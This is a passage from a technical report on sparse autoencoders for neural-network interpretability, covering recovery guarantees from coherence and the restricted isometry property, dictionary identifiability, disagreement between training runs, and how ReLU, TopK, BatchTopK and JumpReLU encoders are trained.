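Tropp's refinement, cumulative coherence, adds up the overlaps between one atom and k others instead of assuming that every overlap is as large as the largest. This helps when a typical pair overlaps much less than the worst pair. However, for k of 2 or more, the resulting condition still requires every cosine similarity to be below ½, so a single pair of near-duplicate atoms violates it.

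Noise makes the guarantee weaker again. For orthogonal matching pursuit to find the correct support, Bruckstein and colleagues give the condition

k < ½(1 + 1/μ) − δ/(μ z_min),

where δ is the length of the noise and z_min is the smallest non-zero coefficient in absolute value. At the Welch bound for 4,096 dimensions and 32,768 atoms, covering 34 active atoms requires noise no longer than about 1% of the smallest coefficient.

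Real reconstructions are far less accurate than this. Nelson and colleagues scaled their activations to length 1, and their standard SAE on Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.166, so the reconstruction error typically had a length of about 0.4. If 40 roughly orthogonal atoms shared the activation equally, each coefficient would be only about 0.16. The guarantee assumes that the noise points in the most harmful direction, which may not be true here, but the theorem still cannot be applied to these numbers.

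### Why recovery can still succeed

Recovery may still succeed when the coherence condition fails, because the condition has to cover every possible support and every combination of signs, including the rare case where all the overlaps add up. If 64 active atoms all have strength 1 and each overlaps the same inactive atom by 0.0146, the total interference is 0.93 when all the contributions have the same sign, but typically about 0.12 when the signs are random.

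Bruckstein and colleagues tested orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only one active atom. For each number of active atoms, k, they generated 100 sparse codes with random supports and Gaussian coefficients and tried to recover them without noise. Both methods succeeded for every k up to 26. The dictionary's spark was 101, so codes with up to 50 active atoms were unique, but both methods became unreliable well before that point. Orthogonal matching pursuit did somewhat better than L1 minimisation, though this advantage disappears if the non-zero coefficients are random signs (1 or −1) instead of Gaussian.

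For large random dictionaries, L1 minimisation changes abruptly from almost always succeeding to almost always failing as k increases. When m is much larger than n, the change happens near k = n / (2 ln(m/n)). With 4,096 dimensions and 32,768 atoms, this would be about 985 active atoms, nearly thirty times the best coherence guarantee. I would treat that figure only as an order of magnitude, because m is only eight times n. In the experiment above, where m is twice n, the formula gives 72, which is far too high.

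The restricted isometry property (RIP) explains part of this success. A dictionary has the RIP at sparsity s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s non-zero entries. (This δ is different from the length of the noise.) In other words, the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code.

Recovering codes with k atoms requires the restricted isometry property at sparsity 2k, because the difference between two such codes can have 2k non-zero entries. If the constant δ is below 1, the dictionary maps no non-zero difference to zero, so two different codes can't produce the same activations. A small δ also keeps the activations of very different codes well apart, which protects against noise. Bruckstein and colleagues cite a result by Candès and Tao that δ = 0.41 at sparsity 2k is enough for L1 minimisation to recover every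 code with k atoms, or to approximate it when there is noise.

The RIP allows larger k than coherence because it measures the combined effect of all overlaps, including any cancellation. For suitable random dictionaries, Shi and colleagues report that the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to k log(m/k), whereas any coherence-based guarantee needs it to grow with k².

Nobody can check the RIP exhaustively for a dictionary of realistic size. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms to examine. Testing a sample of them can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out. For random dictionaries, mathematicians instead prove that the property holds with high probability. That proof does not carry over to a trained dictionary, because its atoms depend on the data and on one another.

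Disproving the RIP can be much easier than proving it. If two unit-length atoms have a cosine similarity of −0.95, giving each a coefficient of 1 produces a vector with a squared length of 0.1, while the code has a squared length of 2. The constant δ must then be at least 0.95. A single pair with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.41 rules out the Candès and Tao guarantee for the whole dictionary. Many trained SAE dictionaries contain nearly opposite atoms, so they fail the classical condition.

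But such a pair does no harm on activations that involve neither atom, so Nelson and colleagues test a relaxed, measurable version of the RIP only on combinations of atoms that occur in the data.

Similar atoms that are active together are more worrying. Suppose two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and each has a coefficient of 0.16. Changing the coefficients to 0.32 and 0 changes the activation by a vector of length 0.07, about a sixth of the typical reconstruction error in the Pythia experiment. The correct code may still fit noticeably better if that error is spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions, but if it is concentrated in the direction that separates the two atoms, we can't reliably tell from the activation whether one concept was present or two.

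## When the dictionary itself can be identified from data

The guarantees for sparse codes assume the dictionary is known. An interpretability researcher has only the activations and must work out the dictionary D and the codes together. If the activations are the columns of a matrix X and their codes are the columns of a matrix Z, the task is to factor X into DZ, with few non-zero entries in each column of Z.

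Without the sparsity requirement, the data could not identify the dictionary. For any invertible m × m matrix A, the dictionary DA and the codes A⁻¹Z have the same product as D and Z. Sparsity helps because almost every A turns sparse codes into dense ones.

### Order, scale and splitting

Some changes to the dictionary A leave the activations the same and the codes just as sparse. You can swap two atoms along with their coefficients, or flip the sign of an atom and its coefficients if coefficients may be negative. You could also rescale an atom, but the convention that atoms have length 1 rules this out. None of these changes matters for interpretation, so a dictionary counts as identifiable if the data determine it up to order, scale and sign.

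*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) describes another, less harmless ambiguity, in which one concept can split into several atoms that each capture part of it. For example, if a dictionary has a spare atom, two atoms could both point in the "dog" direction, with one active on half of the texts about dogs and the other on the rest. The reconstruction and the number of active atoms would stay the same. The paper's definition of identifiability allows such splits as long as positive combinations of the pieces point in the true directions, so requiring one atom per concept would take a stricter definition.

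### Why the supports have to vary

Suppose that activations have three dimensions and each activation combines two of four atoms. Every activation then lies in one of six planes, one for each pair of atoms. Three of the planes contain the atom d1, and they meet in a single line, which gives the direction of d1. If you could find the planes, you could get the direction of every atom by finding the lines where three planes meet.

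This fails if d1 and d2 always appear together, because the data then contain only a plane that includes both atoms, with nothing to distinguish their directions from others in that plane. It also fails if the two coefficients are always equal, because the activations then fill only a line. The data therefore need varied supports and varied coefficients within each support.

Finding the planes takes data too. Any two activations lie in some plane through the origin, so only a third activation in the same plane is evidence of a shared support. Codes with k active atoms likewise require k + 1 activations for every possible support, or about 10⁹⁸ activations in total for 4,096 atoms and k = 40.

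Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a uniqueness theorem that covers overcomplete dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, restate it for a suitable set of codes whose size is k times the square of the number of possible supports. Two dictionaries are the same up to the order and scale of their atoms if both reproduce the activations from that set exactly using k-sparse codes, and if neither maps different k-sparse codes to the same activation. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the set has about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ codes.

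Song and colleagues argue that this theorem explains why TopK autoencoders can learn the same atoms in different runs, since training enforces k active atoms and pushes the error towards zero. However, trained autoencoders still have errors well above zero, and no dataset approaches the size of that set. The theorem shows only that sparsity can determine an overcomplete dictionary in principle.

If the supports are random, far less data can be enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proved that on the order of n log n activations determine the dictionary if it is square (m = n) and there is no noise. For n = 768, n log n is about 5,100, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor. When each activation uses only a few atoms, this rate is the best possible, because it takes about that many random draws to see every atom at least once.

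Their proof uses the rows of Z instead of its columns. Each row lists one concept's coefficients across all the activations. When D is square and invertible, every row of Z is a weighted sum of the rows of X. Adding two rows of Z usually produces a row with more non-zero entries than either, so the sparsest weighted sums of the rows of X are the rows of Z.

Spielman and colleagues' algorithm searches for these sums by minimising L1 norms, so each search is a linear program. They prove that it succeeds when an activation has up to roughly √n active concepts, about 28 for n = 768, and that algorithms of this type fail well beyond that point. Their proof requires about n² log² n activations. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (Adamczak, 2016) reduces this to the order of n log n for a version of the algorithm.

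This approach fails for overcomplete dictionaries. Isolating one concept's row requires a weight vector orthogonal to every other atom, but when m is larger than n, the other atoms usually span the whole space, so no such vector exists. Agarwal and colleagues (2016) proved that a different algorithm can recover an overcomplete dictionary. It alternates between finding codes with an L1 penalty and updating the dictionary by least squares. It converges to the true dictionary if that dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property (RIP) and the starting point is within a distance of it that shrinks like 1/k².

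The problem is easier when the dictionary is known. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) considers networks trained to predict labels that depend on sparse latent variables through a linear projection. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as the projection, and the projection's spark is above 2k, then at the training optimum the part of the activation that affects the labels is a linear function of the latent variables. Each activation then has a unique k-sparse code, provided you know the linear function.

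In their experiments on artificial data, supervised sparse decoding recovered the latent variables almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of only about 0.86 when one variable was active, and did worse when more were. They also prove that if the layer has too few dimensions for the projection, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, so the activation would no longer be a sum of fixed directions.

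### The best solution of a simplified autoencoder

Even if the data determine the dictionary, minimising an SAE's training loss might not recover it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) derives the solution for a simplified SAE. Its encoder is the transpose of its decoder, it has no bias or L1 penalty, and its input activations are exact sums of independent, non-negative concepts. When the overlapping concept directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the true dictionary is one of the solutions that minimise the reconstruction error.

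The codes can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the first of three concepts has a dimension to itself, while the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The concept values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) give the activation (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second concept, which is the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third has a value of zero. Neither further training nor a better encoder would help, because the SAE's code already reconstructs the activation perfectly and is sparser than the true values.

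Their other example uses the three directions 120 degrees apart, with concept values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). The encoder is partly responsible here, because the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would at least reproduce the activation exactly and keep two of the concepts in the right order.

Cui and colleagues prove that these errors vanish under extreme sparsity, as the probability that any given concept is absent approaches 1. The codes are then exact, and the true dictionary is the only solution if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are concepts. This happens because almost every non-zero activation contains a single concept, so no other concept interferes with it.

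This condition is severe. With 32,768 independent concepts, an average of 0.1 present per input would mean that each occurs about once in 330,000 inputs, whereas users of SAEs often assume that dozens are present at once. The theorem also requires that no two concept directions have a positive inner product. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem cannot cover a dictionary with eight atoms per dimension.

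Cui and colleagues propose reducing the errors in less sparse data by giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more concepts. Chen and colleagues instead change the training algorithm, adjusting each atom's bias so that the atom is active at a chosen rate. They prove that this recovers all the concept directions when the data follow their statistical model. Both results depend on assumptions about how the activations arose.

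### A theorem about agreement between two runs

Nobody can compare a dictionary learned from a language model with the true one, so Nelson and colleagues study whether separate training runs agree, which can be measured. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, each with unlimited data, always produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign.

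Two solutions can share a dictionary and still assign different codes to the same activation. Their impossibility theorem, described earlier, relies on four atoms in one plane. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) then has one code with coefficients of 3 and 3 on the first two atoms, and another with 2.24 and 2.24 on the last two. An L1 penalty is lower for the second code, but a TopK autoencoder's reconstruction loss is the same for both. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not how often training produces them.

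To rule them out, Nelson and colleagues use their relaxed version of the RIP, the approximate RIP. It considers the pool of atoms used by either of the codes of two random activations. The dictionary satisfies the approximate RIP at level δ if the usual RIP inequality holds, with constant δ, for every code that uses only atoms from such a pool.

To measure this with little computation, they take the 2k atoms with the largest encoder outputs for an activation, sum each atom's squared cosine similarities with the others, and average these sums over the atoms. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. Their standard TopK autoencoder scored 0.183 on the language model Pythia-160M, and a version trained with a penalty on this score scored 0.114.

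That is a clear improvement, but the theorem depends on the worst case, which an average can hide. If 80 atoms are linearly dependent, the combination that cancels out adds only 1/80, or 0.0125, to the score. So scores around 0.1 can't establish that δ is below 1.

The near-identifiability theorem assumes that both autoencoders meet six conditions:

- They satisfy the approximate RIP with δ below 1.
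- For every atom, some two supports have only that atom in common. For every pair of atoms, some two supports with no atoms in common contain one each.
- The reconstruction error never exceeds a limit that depends on δ, k and the diversity of the coefficients.
- For each support, the coefficients vary in all k dimensions.
- The activations have bounded length.
- The coefficients are the best ones for their support in the least-squares sense.

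Under these conditions, the two dictionaries agree up to order and sign, as do their codes. Any remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The proof follows the argument about intersecting planes. When k activations share one support in the first autoencoder and one in the second, the two supports must span nearly the same space, because both autoencoders reconstruct these activations well. If two supports in the first autoencoder share only one atom, their spaces meet only along that atom. The matching spaces in the second autoencoder must then also meet along a single atom, pointing in nearly the same direction. Repeating this for every atom matches the two dictionaries.

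Nelson and colleagues later formalised the main parts of the argument in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The formalisation showed that their original condition on the diversity of coefficients was too weak. The list above gives the corrected condition.

The condition on supports is much weaker than requiring every possible support to appear in the data, but real concepts could still violate it. Suppose an SAE has an atom for "dog" and one for "animal", and "animal" is active whenever "dog" is. Then no two supports have only "dog" in common.

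The limit on the error is a bigger problem. For activations of length 1 and k = 40, the formula allows an error of at most 0.0066, even in the best case, where the atoms used together are orthogonal. The lowest error that Nelson and colleagues obtained on Pythia had a typical length of nearly 0.4, about sixty times that limit. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee agreement for any SAE they trained on real activations, though it does explain what makes agreement possible.

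### Near-perfect agreement on synthetic data only

The experiments add three changes to a standard TopK autoencoder, one after another. The first keeps the k largest coefficients in absolute value, which allows negative ones. The second adds a penalty based on the RIP score, and Nelson and colleagues call the result an identifiable SAE. The third replaces the single-pass encoder with five steps, each revising the code from the previous step.

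They trained every version with several random seeds on four datasets, always with 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and k = 40. Two datasets were synthetic, one with random true directions and the other with clustered ones. The other two were activations from Pythia-160M and from the vision model DINOv2. The table gives the average absolute cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs, followed by the overlap of the supports (the number of atoms active in both codes, divided by the number active in either).

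| Autoencoder | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, clustered | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 / 0.113 | 0.633 / 0.149 | 0.813 / 0.398 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
| With signed coefficients | 0.935 / 0.487 | 0.804 / 0.393 | 0.873 / 0.631 | 0.862 / 0.524 |
| With RIP penalty as well | 0.933 / 0.487 | 0.843 / 0.497 | 0.858 / 0.526 | 0.846 / 0.585 |
| With multistep encoder as well | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.932 / 0.873 | 0.797 / 0.375 | 0.807 / 0.356 |

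On synthetic data with random directions, the multistep encoder raises dictionary agreement to 0.999 and reduces the squared reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001. On real activations, it lowers dictionary agreement to 0.797 and 0.807, below that of the plain TopK autoencoder, and the supports also agree less. Yet it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions on both real datasets, so better reconstruction accompanies better agreement only on the synthetic data.

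Nelson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to optimisation, and add that their dictionaries may be too small for real activations. Another possibility is that real activations aren't sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions, in which case a more flexible encoder could find many different ways to approximate them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The synthetic data also give the new versions an advantage. The true coefficients are negative as often as positive, so a standard TopK autoencoder would need twice as many atoms to represent them, which partly explains its score of 0.606. The gains from signed coefficients are much smaller on Pythia and DINOv2. Computing the codes separately for each activation, a possible way to reduce disagreement, helped greatly on some of the synthetic data but gave less overlap than the trained encoder on both real datasets.

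### How much differently seeded autoencoders disagree

Even the best dictionaries in the table differ considerably across runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this on larger dictionaries. They trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same atom in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

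The two runs shared 42% of their atoms for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 atoms, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Adding more runs only slowly increased the share of atoms with a match. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's atoms still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

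Some of the atoms that failed to match were still meaningful. One run had an atom for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but the atom matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A good description is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same atom.

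Song and colleagues, who are more optimistic, trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms. This conflicts less with the 42% than it appears to, because even poorly matched atoms can add to the average. If three quarters of the atoms matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2, the average would also be 0.80. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, studied a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

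The average also combines very different values for common and rare atoms. The most common atoms had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for atoms active at most about twice per million tokens. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of matched atoms were in meaning, giving 8.3 out of 10 to pairs with high cosine similarity and 1.7 to the least similar pairs.

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues compared seven types and found the highest agreement for TopK and a close variant. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Chen and colleagues also found TopK the least consistent of the methods they compared on Qwen2.5-1.5B, though they looked only at the atoms with the strongest or most selective responses. The studies differ in models, settings and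 measures, so I don't think any of these rankings is safe to generalise.

The disagreement could arise because the training loss has many local minima, as Paulo and Belrose point out. They also suggest that different runs may approximate a curved concept with different sets of straight directions. Synthetic data show that spare atoms can also cause disagreement.

### Why agreement is not enough

If two runs both recover the whole true dictionary, up to order and scale, their dictionaries must contain the same atoms. When two runs share only 42% of their atoms, at most one of them can have recovered all of it.

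Dictionaries from different runs can disagree even when each contains close matches to the true atoms. Small errors can add up, so two atoms that each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the true direction may have a similarity of only 0.80 to each other. An oversized dictionary can also contain the true atoms along with others that vary from run to run. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 atoms on data made from 80 true directions. The best-matching atoms had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but whole dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of only 0.77. Agreement between runs is therefore necessary only if you want the complete dictionary to be correct.

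Agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, because every run can make the same mistake. Principal component analysis returns the same directions each time you apply it to the same data, but those directions need not be the concepts behind the data. An SAE's loss can also favor the same error in every run. For example, merging two concepts that always appear together makes the code sparser. Runs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, which probably explains some of the alignment that other researchers had found between its dictionaries.

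Testing directly whether an SAE recovers the true concepts requires data whose concepts are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. When all concepts were equally common, three of the four SAE types they tested explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, found atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the activations contained enough information to identify the dictionary.

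When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three types recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the directions they found were for the most common concepts. Runs that consistently learn the common concepts and miss the rare ones could agree well on the atoms they share while leaving out most of the true dictionary.

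This test is hard because there are 32 directions for every dimension. The data had 20 active atoms, while the rule of thumb for large random dictionaries puts the limit of L1 recovery here at about 14, even with a known dictionary. But the concepts were independent and the user knew how many there were, which makes the problem easier than it is for a real network.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the comparison with partly random autoencoders mentioned at the start, using the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This autoencoder's atoms scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 after normal training, and it did about as well at changing specific facts in the model's output. But these atoms could still have learned a good deal, because an atom within that limit can reach a similarity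 of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting one.

The version with completely fixed random atoms explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normally trained SAE, and was worse at changing facts. But at one sparsity level, it matched the trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70 at detecting a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single best atom. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. Two autoencoders with the same fixed atoms would have identical dictionaries without having learned any of them from the data.

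## How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Classical sparse coding runs a new search for every activation. A sparse autoencoder uses amortised inference instead, which means that it trains one function, the encoder, to predict the code of any activation in a single pass. A decoder then multiplies the code by the dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the two parts compute

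z = ReLU(W(x − b_dec) + b_enc) and x̂ = Dz + b_dec.

W is the matrix of encoder weights, with one row per atom. The decoder bias, b_dec, has n entries and acts as the centre of the data. The encoder bias, b_enc, has one entry per atom. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

averaged over many activations. This is the objective that followed from the Laplace prior, except that the encoder now has to produce z.

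### One activation, from input to update

Take the three directions 120 degrees apart as the atoms, so d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−½, √3/2) and d3 = (−½, −√3/2). Let each row of W equal the matching atom, with b_dec = (1, 1), every entry of b_enc equal to −0.25, and λ = 0.5. The activation (3, 1.4) then goes through these steps:

1. Subtract the decoder bias, which leaves (2, 0.4).
2. Multiply by the encoder weights. The inner products with the three atoms are 2, −0.65 and −1.35.
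3. Add the encoder bias to get the pre-activations, 1.75, −0.90 and −1.60.
4. Apply the ReLU. The code is (1.75, 0, 0).
5. Multiply by the dictionary and add the decoder bias back. The reconstruction is (2.75, 1).
6. Compute the loss. The residual is (0.25, 0.4), so the squared error is 0.22. The L1 penalty is 0.5 × 1.75, or 0.88, and the total is 1.10.
7. Compute the gradient of the loss and move the weights a small step against it.

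The gradient for d1 is −2 times its coefficient times the residual, or (−0.875, −1.4). A step against it would lengthen the atom and turn it towards the activation. Only the turn is useful, for reasons explained below, so training keeps only the part of the gradient that turns the atom, (0, −1.4). With a learning rate of 0.01, d1 moves to (1, 0.014) and the decoder bias to (1.005, 1.008).

The encoder weights for d1 do not change, because at a coefficient of 1.75, a slight increase would reduce the reconstruction error by exactly as much as it would raise the penalty. Nothing changes for d2 and d3 either, because the ReLU passes no gradient to inactive atoms. In real training, each update averages the gradients from thousands of activations, most of which use different atoms.

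### The encoder as one step of soft thresholding

The encoder looks like an ordinary neural network layer, but it also follows from iterative soft thresholding, the simple alternating method described earlier for a known dictionary. (Set b_dec to zero for simplicity.) The first of its two operations lowers the reconstruction error. Its gradient with respect to z is −2Dᵀ(x − Dz), where Dᵀ is the transposed dictionary, so a step of size ½ gives

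u = z + Dᵀ(x − Dz).

The second operation finds the nonnegative code v that minimises ‖v − u‖² + λ‖v‖₁, which keeps v close to u and its L1 norm small. Each entry can be solved separately. For a single entry, (v − u)² + λv is smallest at v = u − λ/2, or at v = 0 if u − λ/2 is negative. The new code is therefore ReLU(u − λ/2).

If the algorithm starts from z = 0, the first operation gives u = Dᵀx, and the code after one round is

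z = ReLU(Dᵀx − λ/2).

This is a ReLU encoder whose weights are the transposed dictionary and whose bias is −λ/2 for every atom. With λ = 0.5, the bias is −0.25, as in the example.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the encoder this way, then lets training choose W and b_enc freely so that the single step can get closer to the full solution. One step is exact when the atoms are orthogonal, but overlapping atoms require many. The paper also shows that other penalties produce the other common nonlinearities. The correspondence below uses the notation of this report, with no ½ in front of the squared error.

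| Penalty on a nonnegative code | What the encoder does to each value | Name |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm, with weight λ | subtracts λ/2, then sets negative values to zero | ReLU |
| L0 norm, with weight λ₀ | keeps values of at least √λ₀ unchanged, sets the rest to zero | JumpReLU |
| at most k non-zero entries | keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero | TopK |

### Why atoms have length 1

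As in Olshausen and Field's algorithm, making the atoms longer lowers the L1 penalty because it allows smaller coefficients. Halving all the encoder weights and biases and doubling the length of every atom would cut the penalty in the example from 0.88 to 0.44. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead*, the number of active atoms stays the same, so the code is no sparser.

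Holding every atom at length 1 closes the loophole. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) enforce this in two steps, following Bricken and colleagues. Before each update, they remove the part of the gradient g that points along the atom d, replacing g with g − (g·d)d, which is why (−0.875, −1.4) became (0, −1.4) in the example. After the update, they divide each atom by its length.

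The second measure still matters even though dividing by the length undoes any lengthening. Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients. If the gradients kept the part along the atom, these averages would include movements that the division cancels, and the atom would turn by the wrong amount.

Another solution is to multiply each coefficient by the length of its atom inside the penalty, so that rescaling has no effect and the atoms can have any length. TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, so the unit-length constraint is optional for them. Gao and colleagues kept it because it slightly reduced the reconstruction error. The constraint also makes coefficients easier to compare, since a coefficient of 2 always adds a vector of length 2.

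### Shrinkage

Even when the length of the atoms is fixed, L1 makes the coefficients too small. In the example, the best coefficient for reconstruction was 2, but the encoder returned 1.75. This happens even when training succeeds, because a coefficient of 2 would lower the squared error from 0.22 to 0.16 but raise the penalty from 0.88 to 1, so the total loss would be higher.

When an atom is active alone, the L1 penalty reduces its coefficient by λ/2 regardless of the coefficient's size, so weak concepts lose a larger fraction of their value than strong ones. With λ = 0.5, for example, coefficients of 2 and 0.5 become 1.75 and 0.25, and the ratio between them rises from four to seven. Anyone who reads coefficients as the intensity of a concept will therefore underestimate weak concepts proportionally more.

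Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by keeping the encoder's choice of active atoms and searching for the nonnegative coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders the coefficients rose on average, as expected if L1 had made them too small. In TopK autoencoders the corrections were smaller and had no consistent direction. The corrected ReLU autoencoders still reconstructed activations less well than TopK ones, so shrinkage explains only part of the difference. The rest must come from the choice of active atoms or from the dictionary.

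The ReLU can cause shrinkage even without an L1 penalty, because the same bias affects both whether an atom is active and how large its coefficient is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider a concept whose pre-activations are high when it is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. If those values are around 2 and at most 0.6, an atom with a bias of zero is often active when the concept is absent. A bias of −0.6 fixes that but also reduces the correct coefficients from about 2 to about 1.4.

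### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The three main alternatives to L1 decide which atoms are active without reducing the coefficients that remain.

TopK trains on the reconstruction error alone, so the user doesn't have to search for a suitable λ. A replication in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers and updates, also found that TopK significantly improved the trade-off between sparsity and error compared with L1.

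The disadvantage is that every activation gets the same number of atoms. Training also adapts the autoencoder to the k it was trained with. When Gao and colleagues raised k after training, reconstruction improved slightly just above the original value and then became much worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss at 4k, with an eighth of the weight, solved this but made results at k slightly worse.

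BatchTopK keeps the Bk largest pre-activations across a batch of B activations, so the number kept can vary from one activation to another. Suppose k = 2 and a batch contains two activations, with pre-activations (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 1 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first and only 1 from the second. According to Lubana and colleagues, the implied penalty has a separate weight for each activation under TopK and a common weight for the whole batch under BatchTopK.

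An activation's code shouldn't depend on the rest of the batch, so BatchTopK needs a different rule after training. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, record the smallest value kept in each of many batches, average these values, and use the average as a fixed threshold for every atom. Their autoencoder averaged 32 active atoms per activation, but used only one for some activations and more than 80 for others. Many of the lowest counts came from the start-of-text marker, whose activation carries little information.

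Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both language models they tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity. But when they put the reconstructions back into Gemma, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest setting, k = 16, so a lower error doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction preserves the information the model uses.

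JumpReLU gives each atom its own learned threshold, θ. Pre-activations above θ pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. In the example above, a threshold of 0.6 removes the false activations and leaves the correct coefficients near 2. Training uses an L0 penalty, so each active atom adds the same amount to the loss whatever its coefficient.

Learning θ by gradient descent is difficult because the loss changes only when θ passes a pre-activation, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that the average loss over all activations varies smoothly with θ. Raising θ slightly switches off the atoms whose pre-activations are just above it, which reduces reconstruction accuracy somewhat but removes one penalty per atom. The researchers estimate this trade-off from the pre-activations within a narrow window around θ and adjust θ accordingly.

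JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK ones at the same sparsity. Both kinds had a few atoms, fewer than 80 out of about 131,000 (less than 0.06%), that were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret. A practical drawback of JumpReLU is that the user can't set the sparsity in advance and has to try several penalties.

All three remain in use. Nelson and colleagues call TopK the most popular choice, while *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's guide to a software library for autoencoders, recommends BatchTopK and sets k to 100 by default. Two papers from mid-2026 also use BatchTopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* studies language models, and *VFUSE* looks for atoms that respond to toxins and other virulent proteins.

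### Dead atoms

In the worked example, d2 and d3 received no gradient because they were inactive. That is harmless if other activations use them. But a dead atom, which is inactive on all the data, never receives a gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can't move to a more useful direction.

An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests how atoms become nearly inactive. If an atom points in an unhelpful direction, each activation that uses it trains the encoder to use it less. The atom may then become inactive before its direction improves.

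The share of dead atoms grows with the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues cite an autoencoder by Templeton and colleagues with 34 million atoms, of which only 12 million were alive. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, up to 90% of atoms died without precautions. Two measures together reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million atoms.

The encoder weights can start as the transposed dictionary, so that each atom is initially active on activations that point in its direction. The encoder and dictionary can then change independently during training, whereas Cunningham and colleagues kept the encoder weights equal to the transposed dictionary throughout.

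The other measure is an auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues mark an atom as dead if it has been inactive for about 10 million tokens. For each activation, they take the 512 dead atoms with the largest pre-activations and use them to compute a reconstruction ê of the residual e = x − x̂. They add ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the loss. This gives the dead atoms a gradient, which moves them towards the part of the activation that the other atoms did not reconstruct. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the compute.

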